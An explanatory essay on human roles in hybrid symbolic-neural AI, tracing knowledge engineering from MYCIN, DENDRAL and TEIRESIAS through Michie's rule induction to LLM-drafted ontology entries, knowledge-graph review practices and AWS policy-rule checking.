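# The Human Role and Understanding in Hybrid Symbolic-Neural AI Systems

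## What is a hybrid symbolic-neural system, and where do people enter it?

A hybrid symbolic-neural system, or neurosymbolic system, combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules for operating on them. The neural network learns from data, while the symbolic part consists of statements in a formal language that a person can in principle read and edit. Researchers have worked on such combinations since at least the 1990s, and the label now covers anything from an image recogniser that feeds a rule engine to a language model paired with a program that checks its mathematical proofs step by step. According to *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025), the field still lacks a generally accepted formal definition.

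Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a car that must stop at red lights or for pedestrians. In a simple hybrid version, a neural network receives the camera picture and outputs names for the objects in it, each with a score. A written rule settles what follows:

`stop if red_light or pedestrian`

The network stores numbers called weights, often many millions of them. It multiplies the pixel values by these weights and adds the results, repeatedly, until it has a score for each name. Training adjusted the weights little by little on many labelled pictures until the scores were mostly right. Nobody chose any individual weight, and an engineer who printed them would see only a long list of decimals. The symbolic component stores the rule roughly as written above. An engineer can add cyclists to the rule with one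 more word, but has to train the network on new pictures before it can recognise them.

The usual argument for combining symbolic and neural AI is that each is strong where the other is weak. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes symbolic AI as brittle when information is incomplete, and neural networks as good with noisy data but limited in explicit reasoning.

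The symbolic component reasons from a knowledge base of facts and rules. The knowledge base's formal vocabulary is an ontology, which lists concepts, their properties and the relations between them. A driving ontology, for example, might state that a pedestrian is a kind of road user. *KNOW* (2024), which proposes an ontology of everyday life, explains that an ontology limits what anyone can record and fixes what the entries mean. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes three sources that entries can come from: people writing by hand, algorithms that learn from data, and language models. Writing entries by hand is slow and expensive, a problem that *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, calls the knowledge bottleneck.

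One established way to learn rules from data is inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that outputs logical rules where a neural network would end up with weights. An ILP program starts from background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together logically imply as many of the positive examples, and as few of the negative ones, as possible. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give a toy case with four people. Alice is happy; Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The background knowledge records their jobs and who enjoys lego, and the program finds this rule:

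`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

In English, the rule is that anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys lego is happy. ILP programs usually treat whatever the knowledge base omits as false, so if a person forgets to enter that Dave enjoys lego, the program runs as if he doesn't.

### Three ways to join the parts

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic designs into six types, and others have since proposed rival schemes. Three broad arrangements matter most for the human role because they differ in what a person can still read once the system is running.

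In the car, a network turns pixels into symbols, and a reasoner works only on those symbols. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. The rule requires at least one of them, which has a probability of 1 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.76 if the two are independent. A person can trace the decision back to the symbols that produced it and see that the red light contributed most. As Marra and colleagues point out, such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at 0.7.

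In another arrangement, a symbolic program checks what a neural network proposes. The network is now often a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text, which can write proofs and rules as well as prose. The checker may be a program such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that works this way. A user submits a theorem with a gap where the proof should go, and the model proposes steps, tries them in Lean and revises them. Before the service returns a result, a separate program rebuilds the user's original statement, confirms that the model has not altered it, rejects remaining gaps and non-standard axioms, and replays the proof. Eureka proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, for about 17 cents each.

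The same division of labour works for actions. A "shield" is a symbolic layer that can block or correct an action the network proposes. If a car's network outputs "drive on" at a red light, the shield stops the car, provided the car has recognised the light.

Designers can also impose the rules while the network is still training. Training works by reducing a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are, and the designers add a penalty for breaking a rule:

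total loss = error on the examples + λ × rule violation

Here the violation might be the probability that the network assigns to driving on when the light is red, and λ sets how much the rule counts relative to everything else. Training can leave a small violation in place if that reduces errors elsewhere, and Marra and colleagues stress that a penalty in training encourages compliance without guaranteeing it on future inputs. Unless the designers also keep the rule outside the network, the running system contains only weights, and a person who wants to know why the car stopped has no rule to consult.

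### Where people act

A person can choose the vocabulary, supply examples or sources, state the goal, approve new knowledge, correct existing knowledge, and accept or override an output. Few systems use all six, and different people may do different ones.

The vocabulary comes first because it limits every later step. If the car's ontology has no term for an ambulance, nobody can write a rule about ambulances. Real vocabularies are often small. STUCCO, a cybersecurity ontology that Scaraggi and colleagues use as an example, has 15 types of entity and 115 properties. An analyst who finds a threat that fits none of them has to extend the ontology before recording the threat.

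Examples can come from people with no special training. *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti, 2025) describes Night Knights, an online game in which about 1,000 players classified some 40,000 pictures over a couple of months for research on light pollution. Expert knowledge is harder to collect. A program can extract facts from a company's repair manuals, but a senior technician has to supply what they know and never wrote down.

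Stating the goal means writing a specification, a formal statement of what the system, rule or proof is supposed to achieve. For the car it is the stopping rule, and for Lean it is the theorem. A specification is easy to get slightly wrong. Ganguly and colleagues tested Eureka on program-verification tasks, one of which lacked a precondition that its theorem needed. The theorem was therefore false as written, and Eureka refuted it. Eureka could catch this mistake because it made the theorem false, but a specification that is true and provable will pass even if it differs from what its author wanted.

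When a machine proposes additions to the knowledge base, people decide whether to approve them. Celino and colleagues describe this human validation as very common, whether the entries come from documents or from other people. In a factory assistant that Scaraggi and colleagues review, the software proposes chains of cause and effect that could explain a production fault, and the operator validates or refines them.

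A person can correct a single case or every case a rule covers. Suppose the car's network gives a probability of 0.2 for a pedestrian who is plainly there. If a person changes that value to 1, which researchers call an intervention, and runs the rule again, it returns "stop" with certainty. The network may still make the same mistake on the next picture. Editing the rule is also an intervention, and it changes the outcome for every later picture the rule covers, including ones the editor did not have in mind.

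Finally, people enter at the output. Scaraggi and colleagues also describe a tool for screening cancer patients for clinical trials. Language models extract biomarkers, cancer stage and treatment history from the patients' health records, and the system arranges these facts under each trial's written eligibility criteria. A research coordinator then inspects the evidence, resolves ambiguities and makes the final screening decision.

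### In the loop and on the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has a history in the debate over autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. "On the loop" came to mean that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

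The spatial picture helps little in harder cases, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal one. A person in the loop is a gate, and the process produces no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch. The process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. In practice, one can tell them apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

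A driver can be in the loop for one of a car's functions and on the loop for another. The driver is in the loop for lane changes if the car waits for confirmation before making them, and on the loop for routing if the car picks its own route unless the driver objects. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or object, so the most the driver can do is adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as an anticipatory way of being on the loop.

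A person can be in the loop or on the loop without thinking about the decisions. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop even if they approve everything unread, but Baum and Laux deny that this counts as oversight. An attentive person on the loop may protect the public better.

In everyday use, "human in the loop" has a looser meaning. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention, which covers both gates and switches. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists also use it both for a worker who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Many systems described this way are therefore probably mislabeled.

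### Readable, comprehended, judged

People often defend hybrid systems by saying that humans can understand the symbolic part. They are conflating three claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A rule is readable if a person can follow its notation and terms. ILP rules do well by this standard, and Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. But readability is a property of the representation and doesn't guarantee comprehension, which researchers have to measure in people, typically by checking whether someone who has studied the rule can apply it to new cases without help. Cropper and Dumančić make this distinction in a footnote, where they point to experiments on whether a learned rule improves the performance of the people who receive it. If a system has ten thousand rules, each may be readable even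 though nobody comprehends what they do together.

Judging whether a rule is true takes evidence from outside the rule. The lego rule is easy to read, and most people could apply it at once. But another rule, that anyone who enjoys lego and is not an estate agent is happy, fits the same four people equally well. The two rules give different answers for a teacher who enjoys lego, and to find out which is right, someone has to ask such teachers whether they are happy.

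The gap between comprehending a rule and knowing whether it is true is wider where the subject is technical. In the early 1990s an ILP program produced a rule for predicting which of two drugs is more active. The rule's conditions include that the weaker drug has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 of the molecule and has a flexibility above 6 at position 3. A careful student with a table of chemical values could apply this rule correctly, and so comprehend it by the usual measure, without knowing whether it is true. A chemist might have a view, and could test it in a laboratory. Similarly, a person who comprehends the car's stopping rule still cannot tell from it whether the network's `red_light` responds to red lights or to something that tends to appear alongside them.

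A proof checker can give a person excellent grounds for believing a theorem whose proof they have never read. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, tells users to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Even after the strictest check it recommends, a user has to trust the logic, the checking software, the isolated environment in which that software builds the proof, and whoever wrote the theorem's statement. A user who wants to check the statement rather than trust it must first understand it.

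## What did people do, and learn, when knowledge was entered by hand?

Two Stanford programs, DENDRAL and MYCIN, are unusually well-documented examples of people building a knowledge base by hand. DENDRAL, from the 1960s, worked out which molecular structures could explain a chemist's measurements. MYCIN, from the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Both were expert systems, programs that solve specialist problems with knowledge taken from specialists. Neither contained a neural network, so they show the symbolic half of a hybrid system on its own.

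In the earliest version of DENDRAL, programmers wrote even simple facts as program code. A function called WEIGHT returned 12 for carbon, and someone had to rewrite it for each new element or isotope. The team then moved such facts into tables, where adding one was trivial. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the book on MYCIN that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited in 1984, describes this as the team's first encounter with knowledge acquisition, the problem of getting facts, concepts and rules into a program. MYCIN went further in separating knowledge from program code, keeping its medical knowledge in rules and tables that a general program called an inference engine applied.

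### From the expert to the rule

Most doctors could not program, and the programmers knew little medicine, so a knowledge engineer worked between them, turning what the expert knew into formal rules and concepts. The engineer and the expert began by naming the concepts the program would need, such as an organism's shape, its reaction to the Gram stain (a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups) and the part of the body the sample came from. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this early stage the hardest part of the work. The engineer had to learn enough of the subject to ask sensible questions, and the words experts use with a novice are probably too coarse for solving difficult cases.

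*Experience Using EMYCIN*, by Bennett and Engelmore, describes building SACON, an adviser for structural engineers, with EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN stripped of its medical knowledge. In interviews, the knowledge engineer would "play EMYCIN" by acting out the program. Starting from a goal, the engineer asked the expert for a rule that would settle it, then for further rules to settle each of that rule's conditions. The expert learned how the program worked, which made it easier to think of more rules. Bennett and Engelmore warn that without an agreed goal and an outline of the reasoning, experts typically produce "a confused and unusable web of facts".

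The engineer entered a rule in the 1974 version of MYCIN by typing it in stilted English. The example in *Knowledge Engineering* has four conditions: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut. The conclusion is that the organism is probably a Bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. MYCIN translated the rule into its internal code, then translated the code back into English and displayed it for approval, so the engineer could see exactly what the program had stored. In this example, it had split the first condition into two, one for the stain and one for the shape.

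The engineer then reran old cases to make sure the new rule had not broken them, and took any problems back to the expert. If there were none, the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and the cycle began again. The team later built a library of test cases that ran overnight, with a record of how each batch of edits had changed the program's advice.

Entering knowledge by hand was slow. SACON's first 170 rules took about four hours each to formulate and implement. CLOT, a prototype for diagnosing bleeding disorders, took only about an hour per rule, but its expert was a third-year medical student, and no specialist had refined the result.

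The MYCIN team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others and without knowing how the program would use it. Both hopes were too optimistic. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty number except by comparison with other evidence. Experts also sometimes needed to know how a new rule would affect the overall solution.

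### Asking why and how

MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that concluded something about identity and tried to establish their conditions, either through further rules or by asking the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Simplified, Rule 37 is:

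`if gram_negative and rod and facultative and not hospital_acquired then enterobacteriaceae (0.8)`

Facultative bacteria can grow with or without oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes E. coli. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale where 1 means definite. MYCIN's display listed the first three conditions as already established, so whether the rule applied depended on the answer to the hospital question. Asking WHY a second time brought up the rule one level higher, which would use the organism's family to determine its identity.

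HOW worked in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, the program cited Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asked the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN assembled them from a record of the rules it had tried. The chain of rules ended at the doctor's own answers, whereas in a hybrid system it may end at a network's unexplained score. Scott and colleagues consider printing the rule a sufficient explanation, provided that the rule contains enough information to show why the program acted.

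### Correcting the rules in dialogue

When MYCIN gave a wrong answer, someone had to find the rule responsible. Randall Davis built the program TEIRESIAS so that experts could do this without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session from December 1975. Davis created the fault for this demonstration by deleting a rule.

MYCIN had named two bacteria, E. coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert replied that Pseudomonas was wrong and that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had produced Pseudomonas, which required, among other conditions, that the organism's family be unknown. The expert accepted the rule but objected that the family should have been identified as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then showed two rules that could have reached this conclusion and marked the conditions that had stopped them. The expert judged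 that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so by elimination a rule was missing.

The expert typed a new rule in English: if the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the sample comes from a normally sterile site, the family is Enterobacteriaceae, with certainty 0.8. TEIRESIAS at first misread the two conditions as four, and the expert corrected this in an editor. It also compared the rule with existing ones and found that similar rules usually included where the organism had entered the body. The expert agreed to add the gut as the point of entry. When MYCIN ran the case again, it no longer listed Pseudomonas, and it now included the two missing bacteria.

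Davis argues that an expert finds it much easier to say what is missing from a particular failed case than to answer a general question about what the program should know. This is plausible, and the session shows how far such a dialogue can narrow the question. The session is weaker evidence that practising doctors could maintain the rules alone, because the expert in it was apparently TEIRESIAS's designer. The program's log lists "Dr. Davis" as the new rule's author. *Knowledge Engineering* calls the experiment highly successful but reports that the project's infectious disease specialists never routinely used the whole program.

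TEIRESIAS prompted for a reason before filing the rule. Davis added this step because MYCIN's experts sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make very little sense. The reason entered in this session was that MYCIN had failed to infer the organism's family, which allowed another rule to misidentify the organism. From this, a later reader would learn what had gone wrong in the program, but not why a blood infection that started in the gut should point to Enterobacteriaceae.

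### What the builders said it taught them

People who built expert systems often said that the work taught them and their experts something. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, write that analysing what experts know, case by case, often deepens the experts' understanding of what they do. One example is Pride, a Xerox system for designing the mechanism that moves paper through a copier. Before anyone wrote code, the team produced a document of over 20 pages, with more than 100 pages of appendices, and circulated it among the experts, who corrected errors and omissions. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document to the letter. Where this failed, they had found knowledge that the experts used but had not stated.

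Sometimes the builders had to create the knowledge they needed. Bobrow and colleagues note that chemistry textbooks of the time gave examples of how to interpret mass spectra but never explained how to list all the possible molecules systematically. DENDRAL had to do this, so its developers worked out new mathematical theory. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, makes a similar claim about that system in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The builders had thought they were transferring finished knowledge from the expert's head to the machine. Clancey came to believe that they had been forming new concepts and causal models, and so had been doing some medical science themselves.

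This is testimony from people describing their own projects, and Bobrow and colleagues chose three successful projects as case studies. None of these accounts reports testing the experts before and after, or comparing them with colleagues who took no part. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, describes the team's experiments as "not nearly as carefully planned" as clinical trials. The testimony is fairly good evidence that writing rules exposes gaps, since the corrections survive in documents and transcripts. It doesn't show how much anyone's comprehension improved, or whether an expert who only reviewed someone else's rules would have learned as much, which researchers later tried to find out with students in classrooms.

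### Rules without their reasons

Hand-written rules were not always self-explanatory. One short rule particularly puzzled Clancey in his first months on MYCIN. It said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. He knew what every word meant, but "couldn't understand why the rule was correct".

The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN's rule linked the child's age to the ban on the drug but left this reason out. Clancey found the same problem throughout the knowledge base when building GUIDON, a program meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, concludes that the justifications "lie outside of the rule base". When a user asked WHY MYCIN needed a piece of information, it could only give the rule that used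 it, and GUIDON had no reasons to teach the students.

The layout of the rules also left out reasons. One rule about meningitis requires that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition is a screen, included because MYCIN's developers assumed that children were not alcoholics, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from medical evidence. MYCIN tried its rules in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number. Clancey also found that the certainty factors generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment.

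The rest of the team came to accept much of this. *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that MYCIN's uniform format did not distinguish causes from definitions, statistical correlations and chance associations, so "Streptomycin can cause deafness" and "all E. coli are gram-negative" would look like the same kind of statement.

People can follow the tetracycline rule without knowing anything about teeth, but the reason for it matters when someone has to break it. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, a doctor who knows the reason can decide to accept discoloured teeth. Anyone revising the rules also needs to know the reasons behind them. When Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a successor, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules and their conditions were for.

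When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively, so the missing justifications can't simply be blamed on poor documentation. Experts had stopped using the intermediate steps because those steps rarely changed from case to case. Leaving them out also made sense for performance, since a doctor who reasoned through the causes every time would handle ordinary cases inefficiently. *Major Lessons from This Work* cites studies in which MYCIN made excellent decisions without these steps, though the team retired MYCIN's infectious disease knowledge in 1978 without ever trying it on hospital wards.

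A reason can be satisfying without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the rule.

Clancey's evidence comes from a close reading of the rules and the difficulty of building a tutor from them. Clancey did not measure students' comprehension. Reading the rules is enough to show that they omitted the reasons behind them, so this claim is better supported than the builders' claims about what they had learned.

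### The bottleneck, and a way around it

In 1977 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence". Part of the difficulty was that the experts worth interviewing were the ones their employers could least spare. Much of what they knew was also practical detail that wasn't in textbooks. The work continued after the first version of a system was built. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete computer orders, started with about 750 rules and grew to some 3,500, and Bobrow and colleagues estimated the effort at over 50 person-years.

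Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, thought the problem had a second cause besides cost. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, argues that the more complex a skill is, the more of it is intuitive, and that even experts cannot access the intuitive part. Unlike the physicians Clancey describes, who could state a rule but not justify it, Michie's experts could not state the rule at all. Michie calls the Edinburgh laboratory's tests of this "conclusive" but gives no figures from them, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

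Michie's alternative came from watching how experts train apprentices, which they do mostly by presenting well-chosen examples and explaining rather little. Michie contrasted two routes for the knowledge engineer. In the old one, the expert puts know-how into words and a programmer codes it. In the new one, the expert supplies example decisions and a program induces rules from them. The expert then reads the rules on a screen, checks whether they make sense, and edits them or, more often, supplies further examples to correct them.

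The induction program behind most of this work was Ross Quinlan's ID3. It takes examples described by a fixed list of attributes and produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. ID3 first builds a tree that correctly classifies a small set of examples. It then tries the tree on other examples, adds the ones the tree gets wrong to the set, throws the tree away and builds a new one. Michie observes that people rarely discard their own theories this way, preferring to patch them.

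The most striking comparison Michie reports tested a different induction program, written by Ryszard Michalski's group in Illinois, on 19 soybean diseases. Rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen supplied in interviews diagnosed 83 per cent of 376 new cases correctly. The program induced its rules from 307 cases with confirmed diagnoses and misdiagnosed only one of the 376. After much work, Jacobsen raised the accuracy of the hand-written rules to 93 per cent, then adopted the program's rules as reference material. The comparison covers only one expert and one crop. Because the program learned from confirmed diagnoses, it was not limited to what Jacobsen could put into words. But someone still had to choose the 35 attributes that described each plant, and Michie knew of no source for such attributes except a specialist.

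Jacobsen could use the machine's rules professionally, but a chess master could make nothing of one of Quinlan's trees, a reaction Michie describes as "a total blackout". The tree had 177 nodes and decided whether, in an endgame against a rook, the side with a knight would lose the knight within three moves, counting both players' moves. Quinlan had spent months writing the best program he could for this task by hand. Once he had worked out 49 attributes, ID3 produced the tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as his program and ran five times faster.

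Michie thought such opacity was tolerable in some applications but worrying in the control software of a nuclear power station. He later made human understanding part of his criteria for machine learning. In 1985, his preferred remedy was for people to divide a large problem into small ones and let the machine induce a separate rule for each. WILLARD, which forecast severe thunderstorms, was built from thirty such modules and about 140 examples, and could explain its reasoning on demand.

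## How do machines acquire symbolic knowledge now, and which decisions stay with people?

The induction programs Michie favoured wrote the rules, but a specialist still had to choose the attributes and supply the examples. A large language model can also draft the vocabulary and work from ordinary text. Nirenburg and colleagues tried this in 2026 with OntoAgent, a system that translates English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning.

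OntoAgent's ontology contains about 9,000 concepts, each with 16 properties on average, and took three decades to build. A concept inherits the properties of the concepts above it, so nobody has to enter them again. Anything under DEVICE, for instance, is typically made of metal and can contain physical objects. A separate lexicon connects some 30,000 English word senses to the concepts. The verb "bake" maps to PREPARE-FOOD, with the restrictions that the food is a baked good and the instrument is an oven.

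### From an unknown word to an entry

The experiment used one nine-sentence text on how to replace a fuse in a ship's power panel. OntoAgent's language analyser found six words missing from the lexicon, including "fuse", "holder" and "amperage". The lexicon contained two other words, one of them "stores", but not in the sense the text used.

With TEIRESIAS, an expert had to notice that MYCIN's answer was wrong before anyone could look for the missing rule. In OntoAgent, the analyser detects when a word's meaning is missing, and the rest of the sentence limits what the word could mean. One instruction is to insert the fuse into the holder. The ontology requires the destination of an INSERT event to be a physical object or a place, so "holder" could not mean an event.

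The LLM, Claude 4.5, then looked for a suitable existing concept. There was none named HOLDER, but the lexicon links the near-synonyms "receptacle" to CONTAINER, "socket" to ELECTRICAL-SOCKET and "bracket" to FASTENER. A search for words used in similar contexts added "clip", which also leads to FASTENER.

The model settled on CONTAINER and tested it against three conditions. The concept has to exist, its properties have to support what the sentence implies, and any restriction the new entry adds should not contradict an inherited one. A container can be the destination of INSERT and can have physical objects as parts. The model added that a holder is an instrument of holding, which contradicts nothing. Simplified, the entry is:

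`holder = CONTAINER (instrument of: HOLD)`

Nirenburg and colleagues do not explain why CONTAINER was a better choice than ELECTRICAL-SOCKET, which sounds closer to the thing that grips a fuse. They do follow what they call the good-enough principle. The system uses an existing concept, even if it fits imperfectly, as long as it supports the inferences the application needs, because an ontology full of near-duplicates takes a lot of work to maintain.

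"Power panel" needed a new concept. The analyser could interpret each word separately, but it could interpret the pair only as a construction board with some unspecified relation to energy. Such an unspecified relation also triggers acquisition. A statistical test on a collection of texts confirmed that the two words regularly occur together and deserve their own entry.

The construction board was a poor fit, because the ontology defines it as part of a building and this panel was on a ship. BOX and CONTAINER have no electrical state, which a panel needs if someone is to de-energise it. ELECTRICAL-EQUIPMENT has no door. DEVICE already had dozens of concepts directly beneath it, which suggested that it was too general. The model therefore created a concept and, after a similar process of elimination, placed it under DEVICE:

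```
POWER-PANEL
  is a:          DEVICE
  has as parts:  CIRCUIT-BREAKER, DOOR
  purpose:       DISTRIBUTE (electricity)
```

A new concept has to pass further checks. It must not be its own ancestor, it must differ from its siblings, and it may only have properties that the ontology allows for that kind of thing. It can tighten an inherited restriction but normally can't break one. There are real exceptions, such as the penguin, a bird that cannot fly, but the checks cannot distinguish them from mistakes, so the system flags every such contradiction for a person to review. The system accepts lexicon entries that pass all the checks.

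### How much the result is worth

The text yielded nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, POWER-PANEL and AMPERAGE, and all of them passed the automatic checks. Nirenburg and colleagues present this as a first test of viability. They did not measure accuracy at scale or the labour saved. That would require varied texts, correct entries prepared in advance, and a comparison with the time people take to do the same work by hand. The concrete vocabulary and mature ontology also made the test easier.

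The perfect pass rate is weak evidence of quality. Claude handled every step of the acquisition, even those a conventional program could do, such as constraint checking, so it checked the entries it had written. And since every finished entry passed, the experiment includes no example of the checks stopping a bad one.

The entry for "fuse" may be an example of a bad entry that passed the checks. The model mapped the word to CIRCUIT-BREAKER, with some added restrictions that the paper doesn't print. The text was about replacing a fuse, which melts and has to be replaced, while a circuit breaker can be reset. The problem then carried over to POWER-PANEL, whose list of parts includes circuit breakers but no fuses. The checks didn't flag this because a circuit breaker is a physical object and a device may have physical objects as parts, so an entry can be consistent with the ontology and still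 be factually wrong.

It is also not certain how the model arrived at its entries. Nirenburg and colleagues call the steps described above a "rational reconstruction", which they wrote afterwards and do not claim mirrors the model's computation. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise LLMs for giving explanations that are rationalisations after the fact. That criticism is less serious here because a person can inspect and correct the finished entry however the model produced it. The team also plans to turn the reconstructed steps into ordinary code, which would let people inspect the process too.

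Their long-term aim is for people to become "validators rather than acquirers", and they say the experiment establishes that this is viable. The experiment supports the claim that an LLM with a good ontology can propose coherent entries, but the paper reports no test of people validating them. If the system accepts whatever passes its checks, a validator may never see the entry for "fuse".

### What knowledge engineers check, and what they want to see

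LLMs also help build knowledge graphs, which are knowledge bases structured as networks. Each fact connects two things by a named relation, such as `fuse – part of – power panel`. To build a graph from documents, software has to find the things the text mentions, extract the relations between them, match different names for the same thing, and suggest links that seem to be missing.

Some of these tasks are more automated than others. In *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl reviewed 84 papers on methods that explain their own contributions to a knowledge graph. Fifty-three of the papers were about predicting missing links, and one was about changing the ontology. Only three described human-in-the-loop systems, in which people wrote or revised rules. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these gaps exist partly because tasks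 such as ontology design are still done by hand.

They also interviewed 13 knowledge engineers and researchers between August and November 2023, who described a similar split. Extraction was mostly automatic, while ontology design was manual or semi-automatic and took long conversations with domain experts, much as it had for MYCIN. The tools have improved greatly since then, but what a person needs to judge a proposed entry has probably changed less.

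Twelve of the 13 participants evaluated results by hand, typically by inspecting a random sample. Nine of them did this themselves, without a domain expert. They gave several reasons for not relying on standard tests, including that suitable test data often did not exist for a new subject and that good scores sometimes accompanied bad results, or the reverse. One participant said the main difficulty with sampling was "to select an actual relevant sample".

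The participants intervened at different points when they found errors. Seven changed the input by cleaning the data or rewording the prompt, six adjusted the model or a step in the process, and seven corrected or filtered the output. Many did more than one of these. Correcting the output fixes the entries a person has seen, while changing the prompt or an inference rule may fix many more, which someone then has to check as well.

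The participants' requests for better tools were modest:

- Eleven of the 13 preferred explanations in natural language, alone or alongside rules or pictures.
- Four wanted an indication of how confident the model was, including the option of admitting that it did not know.
- Four wanted the context of a result, meaning the particular inputs that had led to it.
- Four wanted to work in a loop with the machine, so that they could tell it why something was wrong and it could learn from the answer.

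Existing methods rarely met these wishes. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant sample explanations from the published papers and collected 28 reactions, of which five were positive and 13 negative. All five positive reactions were to logical rules or reasoning paths through the graph. Other explanations highlighted words in the source text, and participants complained that these words looked relevant but did not explain why the model had chosen one relation over another.

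This is mildly encouraging for symbolic explanations, but it comes from a handful of people, some of whom had trouble with the rules. One was puzzled by the rules' numerical thresholds, and another expected that rules about long texts would quickly become too complex. Not everyone wanted explanations, either. Seven of the 13 said that opaque models were not a significant problem for them, some because their own work was mostly manual and others because they cared only about the quality of the finished graph.

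Explanations in natural language need to be accurate as well as easy to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the formal policies that control who may use which cloud resources. They found that LLMs explained these policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough to be reliable. Their tool computes the set of requests that a policy allows, and an LLM then simplifies the description of that set. Another program measures how closely the simplified version matches the original set. If the match falls below a threshold the user chooses, the tool discards the LLM's version and shows the formal one.

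In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy at reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 per cent on the hardest sub-task. The gain may be smaller on easier sub-tasks, where there is less room to improve. The result suggests that reviewers can do much better when the explanation has a guarantee behind it, and that without such help they miss most of what matters in a hard case. This is worrying for any plan that relies on validators.

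### Rules drafted from company documents

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered Automated Reasoning checks to the public since August 2025. The service is for companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies, such as refunds or parental leave. An LLM drafts formal rules from the policy document, staff review them, and the service then checks each of the chatbot's answers against the rules.

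An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe software that uses an LLM to draft logical rules from a document. The software splits the document into passages, and the LLM picks out the statements that logic can express. For each statement, the LLM declares variables and writes a rule. If the result is malformed, the software returns it to the LLM with the error. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines everything into one set of rules. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

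AWS's user guide gives this rule as an example:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

One rule in AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* makes a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service eligible for parental leave. The same guide gives a model sentence for a source document, under which full-time employees qualify with "at least 12 months of continuous service". The rule does not cover an employee with exactly 12 months, and it does not require the service to be continuous. AWS does not present the rule as a translation of the sentence, but if it were one, both differences would be errors, and a reviewer has to catch errors this small.

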